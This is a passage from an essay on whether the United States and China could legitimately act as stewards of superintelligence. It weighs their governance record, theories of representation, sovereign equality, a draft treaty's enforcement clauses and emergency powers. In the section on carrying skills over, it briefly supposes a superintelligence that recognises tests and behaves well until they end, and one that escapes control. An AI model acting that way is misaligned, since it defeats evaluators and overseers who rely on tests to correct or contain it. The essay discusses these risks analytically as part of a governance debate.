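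China is more consistent at enforcement. According to the Asia Society, China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as regulatory compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. This is a poor attitude in a company building frontier AI, but it suggests that the laboratories would follow a strict rule on loss of control if Beijing issued one. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions also leave Chinese laboratories with less compute for safety testing. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Washington has shown that it can enforce an order overnight, but officials use this power case by case and without explanation, so companies can't easily plan around it.

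People abroad get the least from either government. The June order lists the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that should get help against cyberattacks, and all of them are American. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system. Hospitals in Kenya run on the same systems, but Kenyans would benefit only as a side effect from the patches that the order calls on the government to coordinate. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department treated foreigners as the risk. Users outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with no warning and nobody to appeal to. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the effects to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region.

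China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a developer that uses a model only internally or offers it only to foreigners. This is a large gap because people around the world have adopted Chinese open-weight models, as *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that foreign users have already downloaded, which gives them one kind of protection, though Beijing didn't design it for them.

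So the claim of a good record is weak on the points that matter for stewardship. A fair reply is that both governments are new to managing AI risk and are improving. If the audits turn out to be serious, or China makes its framework binding, that would be a reason to reassess the claim in a few years.

### Whether the skill would carry over

If the two governments had an excellent record of managing AI risk, some of what produced it would surely help with superintelligence. Officials would know how to get information out of secretive companies, and the governments would have skilled testers and laws that courts had already examined. A government without these would have to develop them from nothing in an emergency.

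But both governments have mostly learned to manage products, where they can correct their mistakes. Washington removed Fable and restored it 18 days later. The withdrawal, if mistaken, did little harm compared with a catastrophe, and the government could also reverse a mistaken release. It might be impossible to recall a superintelligence that had escaped control. A superintelligence could also become dangerous inside the company, before the 30 days of government access had begun.

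Testing may also carry over badly to a superintelligence, which might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Years of reliable results from weaker models would then give false comfort. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised a related objection to current research into reading models' reasoning, that "detection is not prevention" even when the methods work.

A good record would also show how the two governments are likely to manage AI risk, but it wouldn't give them the right to set limits for other states. Someone who has driven for thirty years without an accident deserves cheap insurance, but she doesn't get to set the speed limit. On Raz's account, a record could do a little more, because a long, public record of sound limits would help other states know whether they do better by following them. That record would have to be about the right subject and in a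 form that outsiders could check. Outsiders can't check a classified benchmark or an unpublished directive, however wise the officials behind them were.

### The reply that nobody else has a record

Defenders can answer that this standard is unfair because no other state has managed frontier AI either. Brazil, for example, has avoided mishandling a superintelligence project only because it has never had one.

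The reply has some force. Hardly any evidence exists that other governments would be more competent, so the United States and China can't be excluded on that ground. A wider council would be inexperienced too, and would probably borrow its testers from those two countries.

However, a government can evidently build a record in overseeing frontier AI without having a frontier company of its own. Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release, alongside the US government. The European Union has written binding rules for companies that sell powerful models in Europe, and the Future of Life Institute found that five American companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached.

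Where the reply is true, it doesn't favour the two powers. If nobody has a good record, nobody can base a claim to authority on one. The United States and China do have more experience, but they have it because the companies are theirs, so a claim based on that experience is again a claim based on capability.

The two governments have even less of a record together, since their talks have so far produced only a dialogue and a channel for incidents. They could start building a joint record without anyone else's permission. Each could bind its own developers to the same rule on loss of control, publish what happens when a company breaks it, and let inspectors from other countries see the tests, much as President Johnson offered to open civilian nuclear plants to inspection.

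## Whether two states can represent humanity

The institute's draft treaty denies outsiders dangerous AI for the safety of "all life on Earth". A council that justified its decisions this way would be claiming to represent billions of people who live in neither the United States nor China. If true, that claim would greatly strengthen the council's authority, because representatives can often bind people who disagree with them. But representing someone can mean several things, and the two powers represent outsiders better in some senses than in others.

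The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated these meanings in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Voters authorise a member of parliament to act for them, and can hold her to account by voting her out. A randomly chosen jury represents a town by resembling it. A court-appointed lawyer represents a small child by acting in the child's interest. Pitkin also describes a symbolic sense, in which a king can stand for a country as long as its people accept him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she never explained how these meanings fit together, and she called the concept paradoxical because its meanings can require opposite things of the same person.

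### Whom the two governments answer to

Americans elect a president and a Congress, so the US government has a good claim to represent about 347 million people. Nobody else has authorised it, however much its decisions affect them. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) quote the democratic theorist Robert Dahl, whose friend in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections. Dahl wondered whether the friend had a point, since the results affected the friend's country so much.

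Elections may even make the US government a worse representative of foreigners. Suppose a president promised Kenya a share of the profits from a superintelligence, and American taxes went up as a result. The president could lose American votes over this, and Kenyans couldn't make up for them because they can't vote in US elections. Many Americans support helping other countries, but Kenyans would have to rely on their goodwill.

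China's government doesn't face competitive elections even at home. It claims to speak for developing countries, mainly in the sense of acting in their interest. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), published in China Daily, argues for this claim. The article describes the UN-centred approach that Fu Cong defended at the Security Council, and China's offers to help poorer countries with infrastructure, data and the use of AI in healthcare and farming. It contrasts this with an American approach that gives access to the most advanced systems mainly through alliances. The article is one-sided, but the needs it describes are real, and a government can serve people abroad without holding elections at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Plotke warned that the emphasis on competitive elections was partly a product of the Cold War, when it helped the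 West deny that Soviet-bloc governments were representative at all.

Developing countries have their own governments, and their interests differ from China's. Washington could offer to relax its chip export controls if Beijing dropped a demand for data centres in Africa. Chinese officials would answer to the Communist Party for their decision, and Kenyans might learn of it only afterwards.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven checks that can constrain those who hold power internationally, even without elections: a superior, a supervising body, a funder, a court, the market, peers, and public reputation. The two powers have no superior, supervisor or outside funder, and neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Customers could boycott American and Chinese AI, but most would struggle to find anything as good elsewhere. The two would readily criticise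 each other, but probably not for a bargain that suited both. Reputation would only weakly constrain a council that everyone else believed was keeping them alive.

### A fifth of humanity

The United States and China have 1,763 million of the world's 8,232 million people, or 21.4%, by United Nations figures for mid-2025. The table adds other large members one at a time. Its last two columns show how many vetoes there would be if every decision had to be unanimous. One column gives the European Union and the African Union a single vote each, and the other gives each of their member states its own vote.

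| Members | People added (millions) | Running share of humanity | Vetoes, one per bloc | Vetoes, one per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 1,763 | 21.4% | 2 | 2 |
| + India | 1,464 | 39.2% | 3 | 3 |
| + European Union | 449 | 44.7% | 4 | 30 |
| + African Union | 1,549 | 63.5% | 5 | 85 |
| + Indonesia | 286 | 66.9% | 6 | 86 |
| + Brazil | 213 | 69.5% | 7 | 87 |

India is the obvious state to add, since it would bring in nearly 18% of humanity with only one more veto, while Brazil would bring in less than 3%. The African Union would bring in slightly more people than India, but only if its 55 governments could agree on how to cast a joint vote.

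Each additional veto makes it harder to lower the training limit. If each holder would independently approve a justified cut 95% of the time, two holders would both approve it about 90% of the time, seven about 70%, and 87 only about 1%. Real governments would bargain and pressure each other, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a council with 87 vetoes would probably still be too slow to keep up with cheaper training. A council with seven looks manageable and would cover more than three times as many people as the duopoly.

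The two countries' share of the world's population is also shrinking. Worldometer's *Most populous countries* gives projections that put it at about 17% in 2050, when a halt that began soon might still be in force.

Measuring representation by population overstates how well the two powers represent humanity in one respect, because it counts 1.4 billion people as represented by Beijing even though they can't vote it out. The same problem would arise with other unelected governments on a wider council. This measure also gives almost no weight to very small countries, although their people would die along with everyone else if a superintelligence killed humanity. Tuvalu's population, for example, rounds to 0.0 million in the UN table.

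A head count also doesn't show how closely the two powers resemble the people they would speak for. Together they cover more of human experience than either does alone, but life expectancy at birth is between 76 and 82 years in both countries and about 55 in Nigeria. A Nigerian might reasonably accept more risk than an American or a Chinese person would to get a superintelligence's medicines ten years sooner. Or they might accept less, because they have less reason to expect the medicines to reach them. A council of the two countries could easily decide how much risk to accept without ever considering Nigerians' position.

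### A say for everyone at risk

Most theories of democracy give the vote to the citizens of a territory. The all-affected principle instead holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray illustrate it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which improves the weather in some countries and worsens storms in others. The harmed countries have no vote in Texas, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers.

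It is hard to identify the people a decision affects. Suppose a town can afford either a road through Ann's farm or a clinic in Ben's village. If only people whose lives the decision actually changes may vote, the town can't know who the voters are until it knows the result. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), therefore extends the vote to everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. Lagerspetz, in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), explains that this has no obvious stopping point, because any dollar or hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else. Goodin accepts that, in principle, nearly everybody alive should have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made.

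Goodin concedes that this is not practical. Lagerspetz thinks it defeats the purpose of the principle, since people adopted the principle to decide where to draw the boundary around a group of voters, and it implies that ideally there would be no boundaries.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to superintelligence. If a badly made one could kill everyone, a decision to build it affects a farmer in Kenya, even under a much narrower rule than Goodin's. Hultin Rosenberg (2020) proposes such a rule in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, including only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. The farmer would still count, because Washington and Beijing can each permit or stop a project on their own soil, and researchers have warned them at length about what might follow. Readers who find extinction far-fetched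 could reach the same conclusion from the effects a superintelligence would have on jobs and armies everywhere.

The stakes are also unusually equal. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss whether a person's vote should weigh more when she has more to lose. For most decisions, what each person has to lose would be very hard to measure, but extinction would take everything from everyone, which points towards roughly equal votes on whether to build a superintelligence. The case for equal votes on how to use one is less clear, since a cure for malaria, for example, matters far more in some countries than in others.

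Future generations also have a stake, but nobody can consult them. Lagerspetz argues that someone might look after their interests, but that this wouldn't count as participation because they can't authorise anyone. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, goes further and denies that we can affect people several generations away, so excluding them breaks no rule. People who never exist can't object to having had no vote, but Tännsjö's claim is still hard to accept in the case of extinction.

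Other states would have a weaker claim to a say if the two powers restrained only their own companies. Lagerspetz thinks that only harms, not missed benefits, give people a right to take part in a decision. On that view, Kenyans have a stronger claim when the United States lets a dangerous project go ahead than when it stops one, even if stopping it means they wait longer for new drugs. A worldwide ban is different because it would bind people in other countries. Brazilians, for example, could then appeal to both the all-affected principle and an older idea that Lagerspetz separates from it, that people who must obey a rule should help make it. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges appealed to this older idea when she argued that women who could be sent to the scaffold should be able to sit in the legislature.

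### What inclusion costs

Even people who accept all this may worry that inclusion would take too long. Lagerspetz argues that if eight billion people can't decide something together, it doesn't follow that the next largest group should, because whatever makes a world vote impractical may also make a vote of 190 governments impractical. This helps the two powers' case, since the all-affected principle could be correct and still not rule out a small council in an emergency.

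But the danger of including more states depends on the decision. A veto over lowering the training limit could get people killed. Vetoing an increase would prolong the halt, which means forgoing medicines and money but leaves time to correct the mistake. The two powers might therefore have the authority to lower the limit at once, subject to a wider vote within a few months, but need the consent of many states before raising it.

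Governments could also agree on a formula in advance. If the limit fell by two-thirds every year unless they voted to change it, it would drop from 10^24 operations to about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years without another meeting. A formula can't account for a sudden breakthrough that cuts the computation needed for training a hundredfold, so somebody would still need emergency powers.

A say can also be weaker than a vote. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak in a council and a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. The United States and China could adopt both immediately while barely slowing their decisions, but they could still ignore what they heard.

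### Whom people trust

Pitkin's symbolic sense depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them, and surveys can give limited evidence of that. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted four authorities to regulate the use of AI effectively. Outside the United States, it interviewed 28,333 adults between 8 January and 26 April (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). "Trust" means a lot of trust or some, and "distrust" means not too much or none. The figures are medians across countries, from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) and *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*.

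| Regulator | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Survey respondents trusted both prospective stewards less than the European Union, which has no leading AI company. The EU's lead comes partly from support outside the Union, where a median of 48% across the surveyed countries trusted it.

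But a median gives Greece the same weight as India. At least half of adults trusted the United States in Nigeria, Israel, India, Kenya, South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. By the UN's figures, those eight countries have about 60% of the 25 countries' combined population, with India accounting for most of that share. More people also trusted than distrusted China in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, which fits its claim to speak for developing countries, though Indians and most Latin Americans in the survey trusted it much less.

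Support for the two powers together is harder to judge. Axios says that many people trust neither, which is surely true, but the published totals don't show how many. In a country that matched the medians, anywhere from 8% to 48% of people could distrust both. The two publics would also be awkward partners. Only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI, but Pew didn't survey people in China.

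These answers probably reflect general feelings about each country more than a view of its AI policy. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted it, compared with 15% on the left. The interviews are more than 18 months old, so they predate the US government's decision to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Trusting a government to regulate the use of AI is also different from wanting it to decide whether superintelligence should exist. Someone could trust the United States to regulate chatbots but want nobody to build a superintelligence, or want one built but not trust the United States to decide who benefits.

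### Trustees whom nobody chose

The two powers' best reply is that a trustee can serve people who did not choose it. Pitkin finds a version of this idea in Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician. For Burke, representatives act for interests, which are objective and don't depend on what anyone wants. If that is right, the council could represent Kenyans by protecting them, much as the court's lawyer represents the child.

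Not being killed is about as objective an interest as anyone has, and Americans and Chinese share it, so the reply is fairly strong for a halt. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, argues that when a representative already wants what people want for reasons of her own, they don't need to police her closely. It makes more sense, on her view, to choose such a person carefully and then ask her to explain herself. The two governments want to survive, but each might accept some risk of catastrophe for a chance to dominate the world with a superintelligence. Kenya would bear the same risk with no such chance. Their interests and Kenya's may be directly opposed on who gets the benefits.

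Lawmakers and courts have seen many trustees enrich themselves, so the usual rules require a trustee to keep the trust's property apart from her own, take no profit from her position without permission, and show accounts to the people she serves. A court can remove her. The two powers would find the rule against profit hardest to follow, because their companies would be first in line to build whatever the council eventually allowed. They could perhaps satisfy it by agreeing at the start that neither country's companies would own the result. Showing accounts would be easier, provided that foreign inspectors could check them. Mansbridge distinguishes giving reasons, as a supreme court does in its opinions, from a two-way exchange in which the people represented can also ask questions. Stewards who only published an annual statement would offer just the first, which is the weaker form of accountability.

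Removing a trustee requires an independent judge. The United Nations tried to provide something like this after 1945, when it placed eleven territories, most of them former colonies, under the administration of individual states. Its Trusteeship Council was divided equally between states that administered these territories and states that did not. The Council examined annual reports, accepted petitions from the inhabitants and sent visiting missions. The stated aim was self-government or independence, and the last territory, Palau, became independent in 1994. But the system covered only territories whose rulers agreed to include them. South Africa refused to include South West Africa, now Namibia, and controlled it until 1990.

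Nobody had elected the administering states, so the precedent shows that unelected trusteeship can come with real safeguards and can end. It also shows how easily powerful states decide that others need a trustee. Unelected people can speak for humanity without doing harm, because governments may ignore them. A group of former presidents, prime ministers and AI scientists did so in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, insisting that AI is "not a race between a handful of countries or companies". A council that could forbid Brazil from training a model would be much more like a guardian, which courts appoint for people who can't make decisions for themselves. Unborn generations are in that position and may well need someone to act for them, but Brazil has a government that could send a delegate.

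## The objection from sovereign equality

Brazil can send a delegate because it is a state, and international law gives every state the same standing. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". Green (2023), in *A Political Theory of State Equality*, explains this as equality before the law and an equal capacity to acquire rights. This equality doesn't depend on size or power, so Tuvalu can own territory and make treaties on the same terms as China.

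The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) explains what sovereign equality means. States have equal rights and duties despite their economic and political differences, and each may choose its own political, economic, social and cultural system. No state or group of states may intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever". The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has relied on it as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

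The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* applies the same idea to agreements. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Article 35, in the text published by the United Nations (1980), adds that the outside state must expressly accept any obligation in writing. A state's silence under two stewards would therefore not count as acceptance, even after thirty years. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching rule for treaties with international organisations, notes that the rule's drafters hardly disputed the principle and argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

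One exception could matter for superintelligence. If nearly every state joined a ban and came to treat it as law, the ban could become customary law and bind the remaining states, except those that had persistently objected from the start. An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough to create such a custom.

The law is less strict about how states obtain consent. Under Article 52 of the Convention, a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat of force. A group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but got only a separate declaration condemning such pressure. If Washington got a signature by cutting off a country's supply of chips, the treaty would probably still be valid.

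### Which kind of equality a duopoly would breach

Sovereign equality can't mean that every state has the same power in every institution, since five states have a veto in the Security Council. In his 2004 book on great powers, Simpson separates three things that people mean by it:

- Formal equality is equality before the law. Courts treat states alike, and each state may defend whatever rights it has.
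- Legislative equality is an equal part in making the law. Rules bind a state only if it has accepted them, and its vote counts as much as any other.
- Existential equality is the right to exist, to stay independent and to choose one's own form of government.

In Simpson's history, the privileges of great powers mainly reduce other states' legislative equality, while states that the powerful treat as outlaws lose existential equality.

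If the United States and China only restrained their own companies, they would breach none of the three. Kenyans might have to wait longer for new medicines as a result, but Kenya has no general legal right to another country's inventions.

A worldwide ban is different because the two powers would be claiming to make law for Brazil, which would breach its legislative equality if it had not agreed. They would also breach Brazil's existential equality if they enforced the ban by bombing its data centres, but not if they only refused to sell it chips, since that would leave it independent.

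Brazil could also sign a treaty that gave the two powers more votes, just as it accepted the Security Council veto, because states may agree to be unequal. But the institute's draft treaty asks them to agree to a lot in advance. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the members of the Executive Council approve it, and other parties can only make recommendations. Article IV requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run between the two limits. A Japanese university would need approval from both, as would American and Chinese laboratories, but Japan would have no inspector with a say over those laboratories' runs.

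A state would also lose a lot by withdrawing. It must give a year's notice, and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. This would be a heavy loss for Japan, which makes much of the world's supply of that equipment.

Sovereign equality gives other states less protection once somebody has built a superintelligence. If the United States and China used it to choose Kenya's government, they would plainly breach Kenya's existential equality. But they might break no rule by keeping the medicines it developed for themselves, or by growing so rich and well armed that Kenya's independence meant little in practice. The law restricts what states do to each other but places few limits on how far ahead one may get. Other states that want a share of the benefits would need a treaty promising them one.

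### Whether the equality of states is worth defending

Sovereign equality might not matter much, even if we have correctly understood what it requires in law. Buchanan and Keohane give no weight to a tyranny's consent, and it isn't obvious why a dictator should be treated as the equal of any other ruler.

Green thinks states deserve equal respect because they provide the places and institutions in which people argue about how to live together. Green includes undemocratic and unjust states, because valuable politics is often a response to injustice. On this view, a ban imposed from outside would take a decision away from Brazilians as well as from their president. A more common answer is that equality is a useful fiction that helps keep the peace, which Green considers incomplete. If keeping the peace were the only reason for equality, equality should give way whenever an imposed ban would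 keep people safer.

Green also accepts that equality alone does not settle how states should behave, which seems right. A danger to everyone could outweigh it, but anyone who wants to override a state's equality should have to show that the danger is real and that no milder measure would work.

### What the draft treaty would do to outsiders

The draft is considerably tougher on states that stay out than the usual summary of export controls and sanctions suggests. Article VI creates a presumption against selling them AI chips or the machines that make those chips. It also forbids parties to sell them other "advanced" chips without the coalition's authorisation, and the draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better as advanced. That technology dates from about 2011, so the rule covers the processors in ordinary phones. The coalition might approve such sales routinely,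 but a country that refused to join would depend on the coalition's permission for much of modern electronics.

Most of this is probably lawful. States are generally free to refuse to trade, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary ban on intervention. Sanctions meant to force a government to give up research it has a right to conduct are more doubtful. The General Assembly's Declaration forbids using economic measures to force another state to subordinate "the exercise of its sovereign rights", though lawyers disagree about how much this prohibits.

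Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, is pursuing superintelligence or is about to. The party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force.

Article XII applies to activities "in violation of" the draft's other articles, but a state can't violate a treaty that it never joined. Under Article II, the coalition would also presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Suppose Brazil stayed out and trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly what Scher and colleagues estimate for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025. The coalition would presume that Brazil was trying to build superintelligence, and any one member could decide to attack the data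 centre.

The draft does contain safeguards. Force is a last resort, and any action must be necessary and proportionate, which ought to rule out bombing Brazil over a model no more dangerous than ones already on the internet. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone, and it may not occupy territory or change the regime. Scher and colleagues argue, with some justification, that states frightened of superintelligence would act anyway, so writing the rules down makes the threat of force clearer and abuse less likely.

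But the safeguards depend heavily on the attacker's own judgement. Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council come first only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since a cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the upper limit within days, a government could call almost any case time-sensitive. The Executive Council reviews an attack only afterwards, and because its proactive decisions require consensus, the United States could probably block a finding against an American strike. Only parties may start a dispute, so Brazil could not start one over the loss of its data centre, and it would lose some of its formal equality with other states.

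In *The Coalition*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that deterrence won't work on everyone, because the promise of unlimited wealth and power will tempt some powerful actors. It concludes that the coalition must make it impossible for them to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

### The Charter's limits on force

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action.

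Many lawyers accept that a state need not wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. They usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming, and leave no moment for deliberation. Using force against a superintelligence that was about to escape might meet this test, but using it against a training run that could lead to a superintelligence three years later would not.

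Striking early against a more distant danger requires a much broader doctrine. Simpson describes pre-emptive self-defence in this strongly precautionary form as "not at all widely accepted", and suggests that one could see it as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it expected to produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have. Scher and colleagues cite more recent attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, including the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025. These show that governments are willing to strike early, but not that they have a right to.

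A broad doctrine would also have to apply to every state. If training a dangerous model justified a preventive strike, Brazil would have a stronger case today for striking data centres in Texas than the United States has for striking any in Brazil. Nobody proposes that Brazil do this, partly because it would lose the war that followed. A right that only powerful states can use is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, even if the treaty grants it to every party.

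The two powers have a lawful route to a ban that binds everyone. The Security Council can declare a threat to peace and impose obligations on all UN members, which agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and no parliament had to ratify the resolution first. If the draft required the Council's approval for any use of force against outsiders, instead of treating it as one step to try when time allows, most of its legal problems would disappear. But Russia could then veto action against a Russian project, which would be a serious drawback.

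### No right to endanger the neighbours

The best reply to the whole objection is that sovereignty never included a right to expose other people to catastrophe. Brazil may choose its own taxes and government because these are mainly Brazil's business, but a Brazilian project that could kill everyone in Argentina is Argentina's business too. Defenders of sovereign equality should accept this, because Argentina's independence is worth little if its neighbour can destroy the country by accident.

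The law partly supports the reply. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state's territory, when clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

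The International Court of Justice stated the duty more generally in the Pulp Mills case of 2010, between Argentina and Uruguay. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. If an industrial project could have serious effects across a border, the state must assess them beforehand. The duty is one of care, so a state that has taken care does not automatically breach it when an accident happens.

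Neither ruling deals with computers. Still, it would be strange if a state had to take care over sulphur fumes but not over a machine that might kill everyone in a neighbouring country. Evidence is a harder problem. The tribunal in the Trail case could examine damaged trees, whereas nobody can examine the damage from a superintelligence until it is too late. A reasonable version of the duty would have to accept good evidence of risk, and governments would disagree about how much was enough.

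The duty applies first to the United States and China, because their companies create most of the risk and neither government requires developers to show, before training a model, that they can control it. In the Pulp Mills case, the Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising two mills on their shared river, even though Argentina had not proved that the mill in operation had polluted the river. By analogy, Washington and Beijing might already owe many countries warnings and consultation.

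An imposed ban is hard to defend while the United States and China let their own companies continue. If the danger is great enough to override Brazil's sovereignty, the two countries are probably neglecting their own duty by not stopping those companies. A danger too uncertain to require anything of them is also too uncertain to justify bombing Brazil. They could resolve this inconsistency by halting first, as the draft would require. They would then at least be asking others to accept a limit they had accepted themselves.

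It would not settle who enforces the duty. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitrate their dispute over the Canadian smelter, and a tribunal with one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman let the smelter keep running under emissions controls. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina asked the Court to have the mill dismantled, and the judges refused. Each complaining state had a right not to be harmed by pollution, but that right did not let it set the limits on its neighbour's factory.

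States have gone further and acted on the idea that a government can forfeit some of its sovereignty by acting irresponsibly. In *The Unequal Equality of Sovereigns*, Parfitt (2013) discusses the 2011 intervention in Libya, in which the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians and the campaign ended with the government's overthrow. She compares the logic of such interventions to a fox guarding the chickens. In her account, older states such as Britain and France set the standard for a proper state, and newer states received equality on condition that they met it, so outsiders can use sovereign equality to justify disciplining them.

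Parfitt writes about political and economic standards, and a limit on training runs is much narrower. But many third states would recognise the pattern. The United States and China would define a responsible AI programme after building the largest ones themselves, and other governments would keep their full rights only if they met that definition. The draft's ban on regime change is a sensible precaution, though after what happened in Libya some governments might want a stronger guarantee than a treaty clause.

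### The argument from emergency

Defenders of a duopoly may accept all of this for normal times but argue that superintelligence is an emergency, which can justify acting without consent, just as a fire brigade can break down a door without asking the owner.

International law has a version of this argument. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state can plead necessity if breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea fails if the state contributed to the emergency, which would be a problem for the United States and China, since their companies did most to create it. The plea also cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules, such as the ban on aggression.

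In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered a plea of necessity from Hungary, which had cited environmental danger when it abandoned a Danube dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia. The judges accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive, but they found Hungary's fears too uncertain. They also held that a state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met.

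Superintelligence may not meet that standard yet. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, which is far from certain. But a test developed for dams seems too strict here, because a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. No sane government would wait for certainty before acting on that risk.

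Still, an emergency can justify stopping one project without justifying a council that gives orders for decades. A fire brigade leaves when the fire is out, and other people can usually see whether it is. The United States and China would have an interest in declaring an emergency whenever a third state began to catch up. Scientists from other countries, given access to the evidence, could instead decide whether there is an emergency and leave the two powers to act on their finding. This would take longer, but a standing panel that already knew the projects could probably decide in days.

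The draft does put a time limit on one emergency power. The head of its technical body may tighten the training limits at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The agreement as a whole has no time limit, and a review conference every three years may discuss it but cannot change it. Ending the halt would require both Washington and Beijing to agree. Either could therefore prolong it forever, and together they could end it whenever they felt ready to build a superintelligence, regardless of what anyone else thought.

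National constitutions often handle this better. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60% of the Assembly's members. Copying this rule directly would be dangerous for superintelligence, since just over 40% of states could then end a halt that was keeping everyone alive. It would be safer to let the two powers' special authority expire while the halt itself continued. To keep changing limits without a vote, or using force without the Security Council, they would have to persuade other states to renew that authority each time it expired.

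### China's first principle

China would find it particularly awkward to claim such authority. Xi launched a Global Governance Initiative in September 2025, and Fu Ying lists its five principles as sovereign equality, international rule of law, multilateralism, people-centredness and action. She calls AI governance a key part of the initiative, under which countries should make rules jointly and respect each other's paths of development. In his launch speech, Xi said that countries of every size should be equal decision-makers in global governance. China's veto in the Security Council is already inconsistent with this demand for legislative equality.

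A pact in which China restrained its own companies would fit these principles, as would special duties of the kind Fu Ying accepts for major powers, but the draft's enforcement against outsiders would not. Scher and colleagues cite the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Beijing condemned those strikes, and it regularly objects to sanctions that the Security Council hasn't approved.

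Chinese officials could say that superintelligence is a special case, but they would have to explain why other governments may not make their own exceptions. They would more likely insist that any action against an outsider go through the Security Council. This would be legally sounder than what the draft proposes, and it would let Beijing defend sovereign equality while keeping its veto.

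## The objection from distrust between the two powers

Vetoes would also let the United States and China block each other, and neither government trusts the other much. This practical problem also affects legitimacy, because a council that can't agree to lower a training limit fails Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit, even if its members mean well. Other states might be worse off with the council than without it if they neglected their own protection because the two governments had promised to deal with the danger.

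The two powers might also use the council only against each other. If each used inspections mainly to learn the other's military secrets, and the incident channel mainly to assign blame, neither would be looking for a terrorist group training a model to design viruses.

Distrust could deadlock the two powers and block decisions that would protect everyone, but with too little distrust they could collude at other countries' expense. Remedies for one danger can worsen the other, since whatever helps the two powers agree also helps them agree on something bad. Both dangers could also occur together if, for example, the powers argued for years about inspecting each other's laboratories but quickly agreed not to share a superintelligence's medicines.

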